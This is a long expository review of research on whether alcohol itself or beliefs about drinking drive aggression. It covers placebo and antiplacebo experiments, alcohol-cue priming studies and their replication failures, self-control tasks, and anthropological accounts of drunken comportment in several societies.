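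In experiments that compared all three groups directly, sober men who thought they had been drinking were slightly less aggressive than men who knew they were sober. The difference could have been due to chance, but if it was real, there are several possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is an interaction, in which alcohol makes people aggressive mainly when they know they are drinking it. In Bushman and Cooper's averages for the balanced placebo experiments, alcohol increased aggression by 0.31 in men who expected alcohol and by 0.06 in men who expected tonic, so the interaction is about 0.25. Combining the two confidence intervals gives a margin of roughly 0.32 either way, so the interaction could be large or absent. *Alcohol expectancies and intoxicated aggression* (2006) supports a version of this idea, concluding that expecting aggression can help cause it, but only when the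 drug directs the drinker's attention to something that encourages an attack. An interaction would explain why neither alcohol nor the belief in having drunk it increases aggression alone, but not why the belief alone made men calmer.

Another possibility is that the placebo drinkers were restraining themselves. A man who thinks he has had several vodkas may watch his behavior, and because he is sober, he can control it. Bushman and Cooper discuss a bodily version of this idea, based on Shepard Siegel's theory of drug tolerance. After many drinks, the body learns to respond to the taste and smell of alcohol by preparing to counteract the drug. A placebo with the same taste and smell sets off this response with no drug to counteract, so the drinker ends up calmer than someone who has had plain tonic.

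Both versions fit the placebo group but have trouble explaining the antiplacebo group. Those men had alcohol in their blood, no reason to be careful and, if the disguise worked, no taste of alcohol to trigger a bodily defense. They should have been the most aggressive group, but they were barely distinguishable from the control group. The results for heavy drinkers only partly support Siegel's theory. Heavy drinkers have had the most practice at counteracting alcohol, and their placebo group was the calmest relative to control. But their antiplacebo group was also slightly calmer than control.

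The remaining explanation is that the deception failed. Taylor and Leonard had argued that people in the antiplacebo group feel the alcohol, realize the experimenter lied, and become suspicious of everything else, which makes them monitor themselves and behave less aggressively. People in the placebo group may also become suspicious, because they expect to feel drunk and don't.

Bushman and Cooper tested this by looking at what participants later said about their drinks. If the deception had worked, their answers should have depended only on what the researchers had told them. In three of the four antiplacebo studies, and in 10 of the 13 placebo studies that reported the answers, people who had drunk alcohol gave different answers from people who had not. Bushman and Cooper concluded that participants generally see through the deception. That conclusion may be too strong, since a man who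 guesses that his placebo contained two shots instead of four has noticed something but still believes he has been drinking.

Failed deception can hide an effect of belief. Suppose that believing they have drunk alcohol increases people's aggression by 0.3, but only 45% of the placebo group believe it and the rest behave like the control group. The measured effect would be 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.14, which most of these experiments were too small to detect. In the antiplacebo group, however, people who see through the trick know they have drunk alcohol, so they should act more like ordinary drinkers. That would make the drug's effect look larger, but the drug appeared to have no effect. Failed deception therefore explains the antiplacebo result only if suspicion also makes people restrain themselves, as Taylor and Leonard supposed. Bushman and Cooper preferred the comparison between alcohol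 and control, which involves no deception about the drink. It gives the best estimate of what drinking does in ordinary life, but it cannot separate the drug's effect from that of the belief.

### How often people see through the disguise

Bègue and colleagues report that 60% or even 90% of participants were suspicious in some balanced placebo experiments, and they say the problem is worst in the antiplacebo condition. Researchers can hide the taste of vodka with lime, but they cannot hide warmth, dizziness or clumsiness. They also cannot easily produce these effects in someone drinking tonic. Bègue and colleagues cite Martin and Sayette (1993), who reviewed the limitations of experiments that manipulate dosage-set and possible alternatives.

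Colloff and Flowe (2016) used the full design with 100 women in a study of memory for faces, *The effects of acute alcohol intoxication on the cognitive mechanisms*. Like most researchers who give people alcohol, they wanted to stay below a blood alcohol level of 0.08% for ethical reasons, and they aimed for only 0.06%. They labeled the cups, put vodka-soaked limes in every drink, and had the drinks served by someone who did not know what was in them. A low dose also produces fewer bodily cues, though limes and labels cannot hide those that remain.

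Placebos do not always convince people. In *Effects of acute alcohol consumption on emotion recognition in social alcohol drinkers*, 45% of the placebo drinkers who answered the question thought their drink contained alcohol, compared with 90% of those who had drunk alcohol.

Participants' answers about what they drank may be unreliable even when they suggest that the deception worked. If an experimenter hands someone a glass, says it contains tonic, and later asks what was in it, the person may say tonic out of politeness. Knight, Barbaree and Boland suggested in 1986 that people may be afraid to contradict the experimenter. Collins and Searles (1988) questioned whether the 1986 experiment had really tested for such pressure, and Knight and his colleagues published a reply. If participants do answer out of politeness, researchers will overestimate how well the deception worked. Politeness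 could also affect the main result, if a man who has been told he is drinking vodka thinks the experimenter expects him to act drunk.

### The hot sauce experiment

Bègue and colleagues thought that unconvincing deception in earlier experiments had led reviewers to underestimate the effect of belief. They argued, against Exum, that a meta-analysis depends on the quality of the experiments it includes, and that many of those experiments had not implemented the balanced placebo design successfully. They used a sham food-tasting company in Grenoble to try to deceive participants more convincingly.

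A third of the men drank no alcohol, a third drank enough to reach a blood alcohol level of about 0.05%, and a third drank enough to reach about 0.1%. Within each group, the researchers told some men that their cocktails contained no alcohol, others that their cocktails contained the equivalent of two or three glasses of vodka, and the rest five or six glasses. The abstract lists 116 men, but the method section lists 117, which matches the statistics.

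Before the drinks, each man met an accomplice of the researchers who posed as another taster. The accomplice complained about having to wait, gave him a look of dislike and swore. About 20 minutes after the drinks, the accomplice came back to season a plate of mashed potatoes for the participant. On his way out he kicked the leg of the participant's chair, shouted that the mash would blow his head off, and slammed the door. The participant then received the mash, full of salt and hot sauce, and stood to lose 15 euros of his pay if he refused to eat it.

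Next it was the participant's turn to season the other man's food. A second accomplice, who had apparently witnessed everything, said he would take revenge if he were the participant. The participant then spent five minutes alone behind a screen with 50 small capsules of Tabasco and 80 doses of salt. According to a printed guide, six doses of Tabasco might cause vomiting and a temporary loss of taste. The researchers measured aggression by the number of doses he used. Some men used none, while one used 47 capsules of Tabasco. The average was about six.

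The more alcohol the men thought they had drunk, the more salt and hot sauce they used. The amount they actually drank made no difference. A test for a steady increase with believed dose, adjusted for body weight and the men's general aggressiveness, gave t(109) = 1.99, p < .05. The same test for the actual dose gave t(109) = 0.08, which is almost no trend. There was also no sign that alcohol mattered more to men who believed they had drunk it. The effect of belief was only just statistically significant and, by the standard conversion from t, accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in seasoning that the other factors left unexplained.

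The men seem to have believed the cover story. Only six suspected that their drinks were not as described, four in the placebo groups and two in the antiplacebo groups. To discourage polite answers, the researchers waited for hours and then had a different person, who claimed not to know what the men had drunk, ask about the drinks. They excluded the six men from the analysis, along with 11 who had suspected that the rude taster was an accomplice and others who, for example, refused to drink, vomited or misunderstood the instructions. Some exclusions came after the men had drunk their cocktails, so they could have made the groups less comparable. For example, removing people who notice alcohol leaves an antiplacebo group unusually insensitive to it. The printed recruitment figures are also inconsistent, because subtracting the 253 listed rejections from the 358 volunteers interviewed by telephone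 would leave 105, fewer than the number analyzed.

The measure of aggression was not very reliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well the parts of a measure agree, was 0.53, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Because the measure had only two parts, salt and hot sauce, an alpha of 0.53 implies that they correlated at only about 0.36. Noise like this is more likely to hide an effect than to create one, so it weakens the evidence that alcohol had no effect more than the evidence that belief had one.

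Bègue and colleagues had expected alcohol itself to affect aggression and offered several reasons why it might not have. They measured aggression about 37 minutes after the drinks, when some men's blood alcohol may already have been falling, and earlier research had linked alcohol's effects to the period when blood alcohol is rising. Nobody had used hot sauce to study drunken aggression before. The provocation was also so strong, with a witness urging revenge, that sober men may have been as ready to retaliate as drunk ones. This last reason fits Steele and Southwick's analysis, which predicts that drinking will hardly change people's behavior when they have little reason to hold back.

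But if the situation already pushed everyone toward revenge, it is more interesting that the men who thought they were drunk went further. They may have been acting as they expected drunk men to act, or may have felt that they had an excuse. When the debriefer later asked how much hot sauce they had used, the men admitted to an average of 3.7 doses, although the real average was 5.9. They apparently knew they had done something they should not have.

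The experimenters in the tasting room did not know which drinks contained alcohol, but the hostess who described each drink knew what the man had been told about it. The blinding therefore protected the comparison of real doses better than the comparison of beliefs. Because blinding mattered so much in Bushman and Cooper's analysis, the experiment is worth repeating in a form where nobody who meets the participants knows what they are drinking or what they have been told.

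### A recent test of moral restraint

More recently, Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and Sorokowski (2023) also compared alcohol, placebo and control groups in *Alcohol and morality*, though not on aggression itself. They asked 329 people in Poland how much money they would need to do various bad things, such as sticking a pin into the palm of a child they did not know. A score of 1 meant they would do it for free, and 7 meant they would not do it for any amount.

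For acts that harm someone, the control group averaged 6.33, the placebo group 6.03 and the alcohol group 6.01. Almost the whole difference appeared in the placebo group, who only thought they had been drinking alcohol. Calculated from the published averages, the effect of belief was d = 0.34, and alcohol added 0.02. For degrading acts, such as crawling around naked in a performance, the averages were 5.98, 5.75 and 5.43, so belief and alcohol each seemed to contribute. Alcohol made little difference to unfairness, disloyalty or disrespect for authority.

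The result for harm is what the script account predicts, but it is not strong evidence. The researchers had registered the larger project in advance and added this questionnaire later. With five kinds of wrongdoing and three groups, some differences will appear by chance. The questionnaire also recorded only what people said they would do, such as hurt a child for money, and not how they behaved. When the researchers explained the study afterward and asked people which group they had been in, 66% of the placebo group guessed correctly. Some of them may have worked it out only then, because they had just learned that a placebo group existed.

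### Larger doses and animals

If alcohol causes aggression, larger doses should usually cause more of it. In *Alcohol dose and aggression*, Duke and colleagues (2011) tested this with 95 men and 92 women, who each drank one of six doses, from none to 1 gram of alcohol per kilogram of body weight. For a 75-kilogram person, the largest dose is a little over five standard American drinks. The participants then competed in a reaction-time contest like Taylor's. Their aggression, measured by the strength and length of the shocks, rose steadily with the dose in both sexes.

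This is good evidence that the amount of alcohol matters, and it covers doses that are hard to disguise in a balanced placebo experiment. It is weaker evidence against the script account, because someone who has drunk eight times as much as another person also feels drunker and probably believes he is drunker. In Room's version of that account, drinkers act on how the alcohol makes them feel, so a stronger feeling could lead them to follow the script more fully. The Grenoble experiment separated real from believed doses and found that only the believed dose mattered, but it used a different measure and a much more provocative situation. Earlier findings on dose are also mixed. Bushman and Cooper pooled four experiments in which the same people took several doses on different occasions, and found no reliable trend.

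Animals have no drinking customs, so a learned idea of drunkenness cannot explain what alcohol does to them. *Individual Differences in Alcohol-Induced Aggression* describes experiments in which low doses made rodents more aggressive and higher doses made them less aggressive. The same dose made some animals more aggressive and others less, and left others unchanged. Alcohol can therefore change aggression without a learned script, and different responses to the same dose need not come from culture. But each animal's response was stable over time, like a personality trait. Such differences could explain why one man becomes violent when he drinks and his brother doesn't, but not why Joe starts a fight on one night and stops one on another.

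## Experiments in which only beliefs about alcohol change

A belief about alcohol could change behavior in several ways. The man at the office party might insult his colleague because the bottles and glasses around him bring quarrels to mind, so that he mistakes her friendly smile for a smirk. He might do it because he expects people to forgive a drunk. Or he might notice that his face is hot, conclude that he is drunk, and stop checking what he says. Researchers have looked for these processes in people who haven't drunk any alcohol and, in many of the experiments, know they haven't.

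### Alcohol words and pictures

According to a common theory of memory, people store ideas that often occur together, such as bread and butter, close together, so thinking of one makes the other come to mind more easily. If people have linked alcohol and aggression in this way, seeing a beer bottle should bring aggression to mind even for someone who isn't drinking. Psychologists test such links by priming, which means showing people a word or picture and measuring how it affects their response to what comes next.

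In *Alcohol and Aggression Without Consumption*, Bartholow and Heinz (2006) briefly showed 121 students a picture of alcohol, a weapon or a plant. A string of letters followed, and the students pressed a key to show whether it was an English word. After pictures of alcohol, they recognized aggressive words in an average of 551 milliseconds and neutral words in 562. After pictures of plants, the averages were 559 and 552. The effect of the alcohol pictures was small (d = 0.29, compared with 0.58 for weapons). A link in memory between alcohol and aggression can explain why students recognized aggressive words 8 milliseconds faster after alcohol than after plants, but not why they recognized neutral words 10 milliseconds slower.

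In another experiment, Bartholow and Heinz had 125 students rate magazine advertisements, either for drinks such as beer and vodka or for products such as paper towels and cheese. Then, supposedly for an unrelated study, the students read about a man named Donald, who does ambiguous things such as refusing to pay his rent until someone repaints his apartment. On a scale from 0 to 10, students who had seen the alcohol advertisements rated his hostility at 7.94, and the others rated it at 6.95. The advertisements made no reliable difference to the ratings of students who did not much expect alcohol to make them aggressive. This is consistent with the belief producing the effect, since an advertisement cannot remind people of a link they have never made. But the students had answered questions about alcohol and aggression at the start of the same session, which may have put the link in their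 minds. Bartholow and Heinz acknowledge that asking on a different day would have been better.

In *Interactive Effects of Alcohol Outcome Expectancies and Alcohol Cues on Nonconsumptive Behavior*, Friedman, McCarthy and colleagues (2007) asked students about their alcohol expectancies about eight weeks before the laboratory session. In the laboratory, they flashed words such as "beer" or "juice" on a screen for 40 milliseconds, barely long enough to read them. The computer then displayed a fake error message, and the experimenter politely admitted setting up the task wrong and told the students they would have to repeat it. The students could retaliate against the experimenter in a confidential report to the head of the laboratory.

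The alcohol words had no overall effect on these reports. Students rated the experimenter 6.09 out of 7 on average after alcohol words and 6.14 after the other words. But students who more strongly expected alcohol to make them aggressive gave lower ratings only if they had seen alcohol words. The evidence for this difference is weak, because there were only 75 students and the result was barely statistically significant after an unplanned adjustment for how many mistakes they had made on the word task.

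Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern for nervousness. They showed 71 male students alcohol words or other words, then told them that they were about to meet an unfamiliar woman while researchers observed. Again the alcohol words had no overall effect, but after seeing them, men who believed that alcohol relaxes people were more willing to meet her alone, face to face and for longer. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the men found the prospect frightening and exciting, and that the alcohol words reduced the fear and let the eagerness show. If so, this was a kind of release, but caused by a belief about alcohol rather than by the drug, as the release account holds.

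Friedman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which men who expected alcohol to increase sexual desire rated women in photographs as more attractive after seeing words related to alcohol. The words did not similarly raise their ratings of the women's intelligence.

In *Effects of alcohol and weapon cues on aggressive thoughts and behaviors*, Subra, Muller and colleagues (2010), including Bègue and Bushman, replicated the finding about aggressive words. They also showed that people became more aggressive toward the experimenter after seeing alcohol cues too briefly to notice them. The alcohol cues had as large an effect as cues directly related to aggression. They concluded that people can become aggressive without drinking any alcohol.

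In *Are You Insulting Me?*, Pedersen, Vasquez and colleagues (2014) asked when this happens. Students wrote an essay and then saw either alcohol words or other words. Next, some read a comment on their essay from an invented fellow student, "This is one of the worst essays I have ever read." Others read a vaguer comment, "I don't even know where to begin," and a third group got no comment. The students then decided how long the other person should hold a hand in painfully cold water.

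Alcohol words clearly increased the time only after the vague comment (d = 0.72). After the plain insult, students punished the other person fairly harshly whichever words they had seen. In a second experiment, all the students received the vague comment. Those who had seen alcohol words chose 31 seconds on average, compared with 21 for the rest, and rated the other student as more hostile. If the effect is real, the alcohol words seem to have changed what the students thought the comment meant, as with the mistaken smirk at the party.

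The effect disappeared within 15 minutes. When students spent seven minutes drawing a map of the campus before choosing, the gap had already shrunk to about five seconds and was no longer statistically significant. People at a party keep getting reminders of alcohol all evening, so the short duration matters less there than in a laboratory. But priming is a poor explanation of the Grenoble hot sauce experiment by Bègue and colleagues, because the men took revenge more than half an hour after their drinks, unless they were still thinking about what they had drunk.

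People in priming experiments know they are sober, so they have no drunken role to play. The experiments therefore test one part of the script account, the idea that people have learned a link between alcohol and aggression that can affect them without their noticing.

### Whether the priming results hold up

Psychologists have become much more skeptical of priming since these experiments began. One reason is *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021), in which 29 laboratories repeated a 1979 experiment by Srull and Wyer. In the original, people who unscrambled sentences about hostile acts then judged an ambiguous character as more hostile, by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Using the same character, the 29 laboratories tested 2,123 people and found an effect size of 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.22. Each laboratory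 also wrote its own sentences and story to suit local participants, and these gave an effect size of 0.05 among 2,579 people. McCarthy and colleagues advised researchers not to spend more money looking for the effect with such methods.

They did not test alcohol cues. But Bartholow and Heinz took the story about Donald from the same 1979 study, and their published averages imply an effect size of about 0.6. It would be surprising if beer advertisements changed people's judgments of a stranger much more than two dozen sentences about hitting and hurting do.

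Bartholow's group had reported that after seeing alcohol advertisements, people more often mistook a tool for a gun if they had just seen a Black face. In *Effects of Exposure to Alcohol-Related Cues on Racial Prejudice*, Stepanova, Bartholow and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar effect using a word recognition task. With 118 students, they found weak evidence that alcohol advertisements made attitudes toward Black people less positive (p = .076). They then published a plan for repeating the experiment, ran it with 152 people, and did not find the effect (p = .38).

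Stepanova and colleagues suggest reasons why the second experiment might have missed a real effect. Their task detected no racial bias even in people who had seen no alcohol advertisements, so it may have been a poor measure. The task was also long, so the influence of the advertisements could have worn off. These explanations are plausible, but an effect that appears only on certain tasks and disappears within minutes is hard to disprove.

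They also note that the effects of alcohol cues depend on people's expectancies in some experiments but not in others, including the one by Subra and colleagues. This matters for the script account because if a picture of a beer bottle affects people equally whatever they think alcohol does, the belief is probably not the cause. The strongest claim, that alcohol cues alone make sober people aggressive, therefore has fairly weak support. Pedersen and colleagues found the same effect twice, which is some evidence for it, but it needs a test as large as the one McCarthy and colleagues ran.

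### Drink as an excuse

Someone who has drunk a placebo can blame alcohol for what he does next, but a student who has only seen the word "beer" cannot. Bartholow and Heinz think that having this excuse may change how placebo drinkers behave. If so, a drinker could act differently without feeling any different, as long as he thinks the usual penalties no longer apply.

In a 2010 experiment by Freeman and others, described by Stepanova and colleagues, alcohol cues made people more willing to do things they would usually hold back from in company, but only if they thought the experimenter was monitoring their responses. People who thought nobody was watching had no social pressure to escape. Even those who thought they were being watched couldn't use drinking as an excuse, since they had not drunk anything. They may instead have linked alcohol with occasions when people judge each other less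 strictly, in which case they only imagined the time out.

Placebo experiments cannot easily isolate the effect of having an excuse, because fake vodka also gives a man a role to play and a reason to think his self-control is weaker. It is unclear whether participants even feel excused. In the Grenoble experiment, the men understated how much hot sauce they had used, which they would have had less reason to do if they thought the vodka fully excused them.

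A better test would separate a man's belief that he has been drinking from his belief about whether the other person thinks he has. Researchers could convince him that he has drunk vodka but that the person he is dealing with thinks he is sober. If he is aggressive mainly because he has an excuse, he should now behave himself. If he is following a learned idea of how drunk people act, or thinks he has lost control, seeming sober to the other person should make less difference.

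### Looking for signs of drunkenness

Someone who expects to feel drunk may notice sensations he would otherwise ignore, such as the warmth of a room or a moment of dizziness, and take them as signs that the drink is working.

In *Nucleus accumbens functional connectivity changes underlying alcohol expectancies in bipolar disorder* (2025), Lippard, Kirsch and colleagues studied how drunk people feel on a placebo. They told 28 young adults with bipolar disorder and 26 without it that they would drink alcohol on two days. On one of those days, the vodka bottle contained flat tonic water, and the researchers had wiped the table with tequila to provide the smell. The participants with bipolar disorder reported feeling more intoxicated than the others on both the placebo and real alcohol, so they may notice or report bodily feelings more readily in general. Among the participants with bipolar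 disorder, those who felt more relief from anxiety on the placebo tended to drink more and have more alcohol problems later. The researchers left out anyone who did not think the placebo contained alcohol, so the experiment does not measure how often people are convinced.

A placebo seems to imitate some of the feelings of drunkenness better than others. In *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition*, students given a placebo estimated that they had drunk about two standard drinks, and those given alcohol estimated about four. The alcohol group felt clearly more sedated than the placebo group, but the groups did not differ significantly in how stimulated they felt.

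The drinkers studied by Winograd and colleagues reported broader changes in their personalities than trained raters saw, perhaps because people who look for changes in themselves find ones that nobody else can see. But the drinkers also had access to thoughts and moods that don't show up on a recording, so the raters may have missed some real changes. And because the drinkers had drunk real alcohol, the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from belief.

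Self-observation does not always confirm what people expect. Bartholow and Heinz cite a 2003 study of bar drinkers by Wall, Thrussell and Lalonde, who found that people expected alcohol to make them more aggressive and take more risks, but that their experience of being drunk did not match these expectations. If people simply saw whatever they were looking for, the two should have matched.

### Self-control after a fake drink

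A man who thinks he is drunk may also try less hard to control himself, or expect to fail. Researchers have studied this with computer tasks in which people correct mistakes or stop themselves from pressing a key.

People usually slow down just after making a mistake. In *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments*, 45 men named the ink color of words such as "red" printed in green. Men who knew they were sober slowed by 80 milliseconds after a mistake, those given a placebo by 43 and those given alcohol by 39. All 15 men in the placebo group apparently believed they had drunk alcohol. Bombeke and colleagues, who ran the experiment, think that people who believe they are drunk expect to make mistakes and so are less surprised when they do.

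This is hard to dismiss as acting. A man pretending to be drunk would probably make more mistakes, but the placebo group did not. Few people also know that drunk men slow down less after an error. Still, each group had only 15 men, and the difference between the placebo and control groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). Alcohol itself also had no detectable effect on the number of mistakes or on how much the conflicting words slowed the men down, although the alcohol group had reached a blood alcohol level of about 0.1%.

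Liu and colleagues found little effect of belief in their larger study of 106 students, which compared placebo and real drinks. Participants had to sort words from nonsense and hold back their response if the letters turned red. Believing that they had drunk alcohol made no significant difference to how quickly they could stop. The women on the placebo took longest to stop, but the researchers had not predicted this. They contrast their results with those of Zack and colleagues, who found that male problem drinkers took longer to stop on a placebo than with no drink, and longer still on alcohol.

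Liu and colleagues also had people follow a drifting bottle on a screen with the mouse and stop whenever they felt the urge. Alcohol made people about a third less likely to stop at any given moment. The placebo group behaved much like the sober group. There was a hint that people who believed they had drunk alcohol stopped more often at first and less often later, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that these people began by making an extra effort to control themselves. Such an effort would help explain why placebo drinkers are sometimes calmer than people who know they are sober.

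In *The effects of placebo and moderate dose alcohol on attentional bias* (2021), the same people received alcohol, a placebo and a control drink on different days. Both alcohol and the placebo weakened their self-control on tasks and made them want a drink more, but only alcohol made them drink more in a taste test afterward. By contrast, belief increased how much people drank in the 1973 experiment by Marlatt and his colleagues, where the belief was about the drinks they were tasting and not about an earlier one.

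Believing that they have drunk alcohol may also affect how accurately people remember things. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Assefi and Garry as evidence for this, though William Miller's summary of the early placebo studies had attributed effects on memory mostly to the alcohol itself.

The results of these tasks are too inconsistent to show that believing one is drunk generally weakens self-control. They are also weak evidence about rudeness or violence, since a person can be slow to stop pressing a key without being more likely to insult a colleague.

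### How people learn what alcohol does

Many people have expectancies about alcohol before their first drink, so these beliefs may not simply be accurate descriptions of the drug learned by drinking it. Bartholow and Heinz cite several studies showing that elementary school children with no drinking experience already have such expectancies, and they point to television and other media as one source. They also think the mismatch in the study of bar drinkers suggests that people learn to expect aggression from drinking mainly through indirect sources.

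This supports the script account's assumption that people can know how a drunk person is supposed to behave before they have ever been drunk. It doesn't show where those expectations originally came from. A child may learn to expect drunk people to fight by watching a drunk uncle start fights, but the uncle may have been fighting because of what alcohol did to his brain.

Among adults it is harder to tell whether the belief or the behavior came first. In the study by Bartholow and Heinz, students who expected alcohol to make them aggressive were more likely to report having been in a fight or seriously hurt someone while drinking. The correlation was 0.21, so expectancy accounted for only about 4% of the variation in these reports. Some students may have become aggressive because they expected to, and others may have come to expect it after a fight.

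### Changing what people expect

Researchers could better test whether expectancies affect behavior by changing people's expectancies and seeing whether their behavior changes too. Some colleges try to change students' expectancies to reduce their drinking. In a typical expectancy challenge, students socialize over drinks, some of which secretly contain no alcohol, and then guess who drank alcohol. Their wrong guesses are meant to teach them that much of the fun came from what they expected.

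The effects on drinking are modest. *Individual-Focused Approaches to the Prevention of College Student Drinking*, a review, lists effect sizes of 0.30 to 0.35 for drinks per week one month after an expectancy challenge. In a separate comparison in the review, with follow-ups at one, three and six months, the effect sizes for total alcohol use were 0.01 to 0.20. Brief counseling with personal feedback did somewhat better, at 0.16 to 0.25. *Difficulties with positive, but not negative, emotion regulation* reports effect sizes of 0.13 to 0.36 for reductions in hazardous drinking after programs that target positive expectancies. Those figures compare the same students before and after a program, so they may include changes that would have happened anyway.

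These programs mostly try to change the belief that alcohol makes people sociable or sexually confident, and they measure how much students drink. A more useful experiment for the script account would be to convince people that alcohol does not make anyone aggressive, give them a real drink, and then provoke them.

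## Ethnographic evidence that drunken conduct follows local norms

An experimenter can change what people expect of alcohol only slightly and for a short time. Societies teach their members about drunkenness from childhood, and different societies teach different things. Anthropologists can therefore compare how people with very different ideas about alcohol behave when they drink it. MacAndrew and Edgerton, whom TIME introduced as two UCLA social scientists, built *Drunken Comportment* on such comparisons. Their argument has four steps:

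1. Some peoples drink heavily and often without becoming violent or sexually disorderly.
2. Among peoples who do misbehave when drunk, conduct differs from one occasion to another and has changed over time.
3. Even people who behave wildly when drunk keep within certain limits.
4. The drug is the same in all these cases, so it cannot by itself explain drunken comportment.

MacAndrew and Edgerton reasoned that if alcohol's toxic action disabled the conscience in one society, it should do so in every society.

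They also proposed that people learn what their society "knows" about drinking, act on it, and so become living confirmation that it is true, an idea Orbe quotes in *Opfindelsen af alkoholisme* (The Invention of Alcoholism). If so, people who grow up with the release account will see it confirmed at parties. This explanation needs more support than the four steps provide, because if the drug alone does not determine how drunk people act, their immediate surroundings might, as the impairment account holds, without any learned idea of drunkenness.

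### The Camba of Bolivia

The best-known example of heavy drinking without disorder comes from Dwight Heath, an American anthropologist who studied the Camba in the 1950s. *Alcohol and Culture* (Mandelbaum, 1965) summarizes his findings. The Camba were about 80,000 peasants, mostly of mixed descent, in a remote part of eastern Bolivia. They drank undiluted cane spirit that was 89% alcohol, more than twice as strong as vodka. Most of the men took part in drinking bouts that could last a whole weekend. A man might pass out several times, quickly drinking himself into a stupor again whenever he woke up. Yet Heath reported that the drinkers rarely fought or made sexual advances.

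Mandelbaum describes the men as talkative and sociable for the first two or three hours of a bout, so they had time to start fights before they passed out. Being too drunk to misbehave therefore probably doesn't explain why they didn't.

Mandelbaum suggested that Camba men drank because they feared one another, and that alcohol gave them a few hours of company and then let them escape into unconsciousness. He had borrowed part of this theory from a study of a Peruvian town where people kept to themselves and distrusted their neighbors. In a comment printed with the article, Heath called such speculation unsupported and inaccurate. He wrote that the Camba were much more open than the Peruvians, and that a man who woke from a stupor eagerly rejoined the party.

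Heath thought the Camba drank for company, which they otherwise had little of. Veterans of the Chaco War, which Bolivia fought against Paraguay in the 1930s, did not drink at their annual reunion, where they already felt close to one another. The few Camba who belonged to strict Protestant churches met several evenings a week and did not drink. By 1964 Heath had reported that the weekend bouts had almost disappeared in six years. Most farmers had joined peasant leagues, whose meetings gave them another reason to get together. The Camba were now drinking less, which shows how fast a drinking custom can change but not that they behaved differently when drunk.

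Mandelbaum also cites a 1962 study of the Tiriki of Kenya. Beer was part of almost all social life for Tiriki men. Drinkers showed very little aggression, and others quickly stopped any that occurred. Drinkers may therefore have stayed orderly partly because others restrained them, whatever alcohol did to their self-control.

### The same people on different occasions

Because two peoples may differ in many ways besides their ideas about alcohol, it is more informative when the same people behave differently on different occasions. The anthropologist Mac Marshall collected examples in "Four Hundred Rabbits," his chapter in Room and Collins. The title comes from an Aztec term for pulque, a drink made from agave sap, reportedly used because pulque affected people in so many different ways.

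In 1940 Ruth Bunzel described drinking in Chichicastenango, Guatemala. Men who drank during religious ceremonies kept their dignity and carried out their duties, even if they needed help getting around. When the same men drank in taverns, they wept, quarreled and behaved promiscuously.

In 1972, Joseph Westermeyer reported an even closer comparison among the Chippewa of Minnesota. He distinguished "white drinking" from "Indian drinking". In the white style, people were restrained and behaved much as they did when sober. In the Indian style, they might stagger and talk loudly after one or two drinks, become very cheerful and flirtatious, and later cry, argue or fight. Westermeyer saw the same person drink in the white style at a white bar and in the Indian style at an Indian bar on the same evening. When Chippewa acquaintances unexpectedly ran into him in an Indian bar, some of them dropped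 the drunken manner until the conversation ended.

The release account has trouble explaining this, because if alcohol had removed people's restraint, it should not return when an acquaintance walks in. The impairment account can explain it more easily, since a respected outsider in front of a drinker is a prominent reason to behave. The same goes for Edwin Lemert's observation that drunken Salish men on the Northwest coast suddenly became competent when they had to start a boat's motor or steer through dangerous water.

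But impairment cannot explain why people act drunk when they have hardly drunk any alcohol. Lemert also heard stories of Salish people who acted drunk after white people gave them a soft drink from a whisky bottle. This would be a crude placebo condition, but stories that white people tell about gullible Indians are poor evidence. Marshall had better evidence from his own fieldwork.

### Drinking on Truk

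In the 1970s Marshall lived in a village on Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia, and described its drinkers in *Weekend Warriors* (1979). The young men drank together, passing around a cup, and afterward some of them shouted war cries, staggered about and fought. The Trukese considered a man drunk after one drink. They did not hold drunk people responsible for what they did, and used the same word for them as for the mentally ill. Several times, Marshall saw a man sit out the early rounds, join in for perhaps one drink, and then attack someone or go down to the village to cause trouble. One drink is unlikely to have removed much restraint. Marshall thought these men needed others to see them drinking so that they would have an excuse.

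Children gathered to watch these performances. By the age of eight or ten, boys were practicing the swagger and the war cries. They sniffed empty bottles, then staggered around and fell over, but unlike the drunks, they ended up giggling.

The young men stopped brawling in their mid-thirties. According to Marshall, they went on drinking about as much as before, but people now expected them to act responsibly and ridiculed them if they did not. He attributed the change to these expectations rather than to inhibitions growing stronger with age. This is plausible, but sober men also tend to fight less as they get older, so expectations may not explain the whole change. Attacks by men who have had only one drink are stronger evidence for the script account.

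### Time out and its limits

MacAndrew and Edgerton's idea of time out, in which drunk people are relieved of some accountability, is meant to explain how they can behave badly and still be following rules. At the conference that Room and Collins recorded, MacAndrew called this relief a "bounded option". Drinkers need not use it, it covers only some offenses, and it works only if other people accept it. As an example, he described overhearing a woman in a university cafeteria ask her partner what had got into him the night before. When he said he had been "pretty smashed", she replied, "Is that the best you can do?"

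People who know that drunkenness is accepted as an excuse can plan to use it. Jerrold Levy and Stephen Kunitz suggested in 1974 that Navajo men got drunk so that they could beat their wives, rather than beating them because they were drunk. In colonial Mexico, a judge remarked that Indians often drank before committing a crime because they counted on escaping punishment. The judge may have distrusted defendants and exaggerated, but the strategy would have made sense, since colonial courts often gave lighter sentences to offenders who had been drunk.

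The psychologist Peele, in *Do you agree with Robin Room that alcohol 'causes' aggression and violence?*, cites an example from *Drunken Comportment* of the limits on drunken behavior. In some societies drunkenness leads to sexual orgies, but people still obey the incest taboo. The taboo covers such distant relatives, by blood and by marriage, that outsiders cannot understand who is forbidden to whom. To obey it, drunken people must remember these relationships and act on them during an orgy. Peele does not name the societies, which makes the example hard to check. If it is accurate, alcohol does not remove sexual restraint in general, because drunken people still avoid forbidden relatives.

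Lemert doubted that drunken people were free from blame. The Salish people he knew remembered for years what others had done while drunk. They told him about an eye lost in a brawl, a baby burned after a drunken father knocked it out of its crib, and a mother whose companions had supposedly pushed her off a boat at night. The victims often took revenge when they were drunk themselves. Lemert suggested that people had failed to punish the offenders at the time because they lacked the means, not because they excused them.

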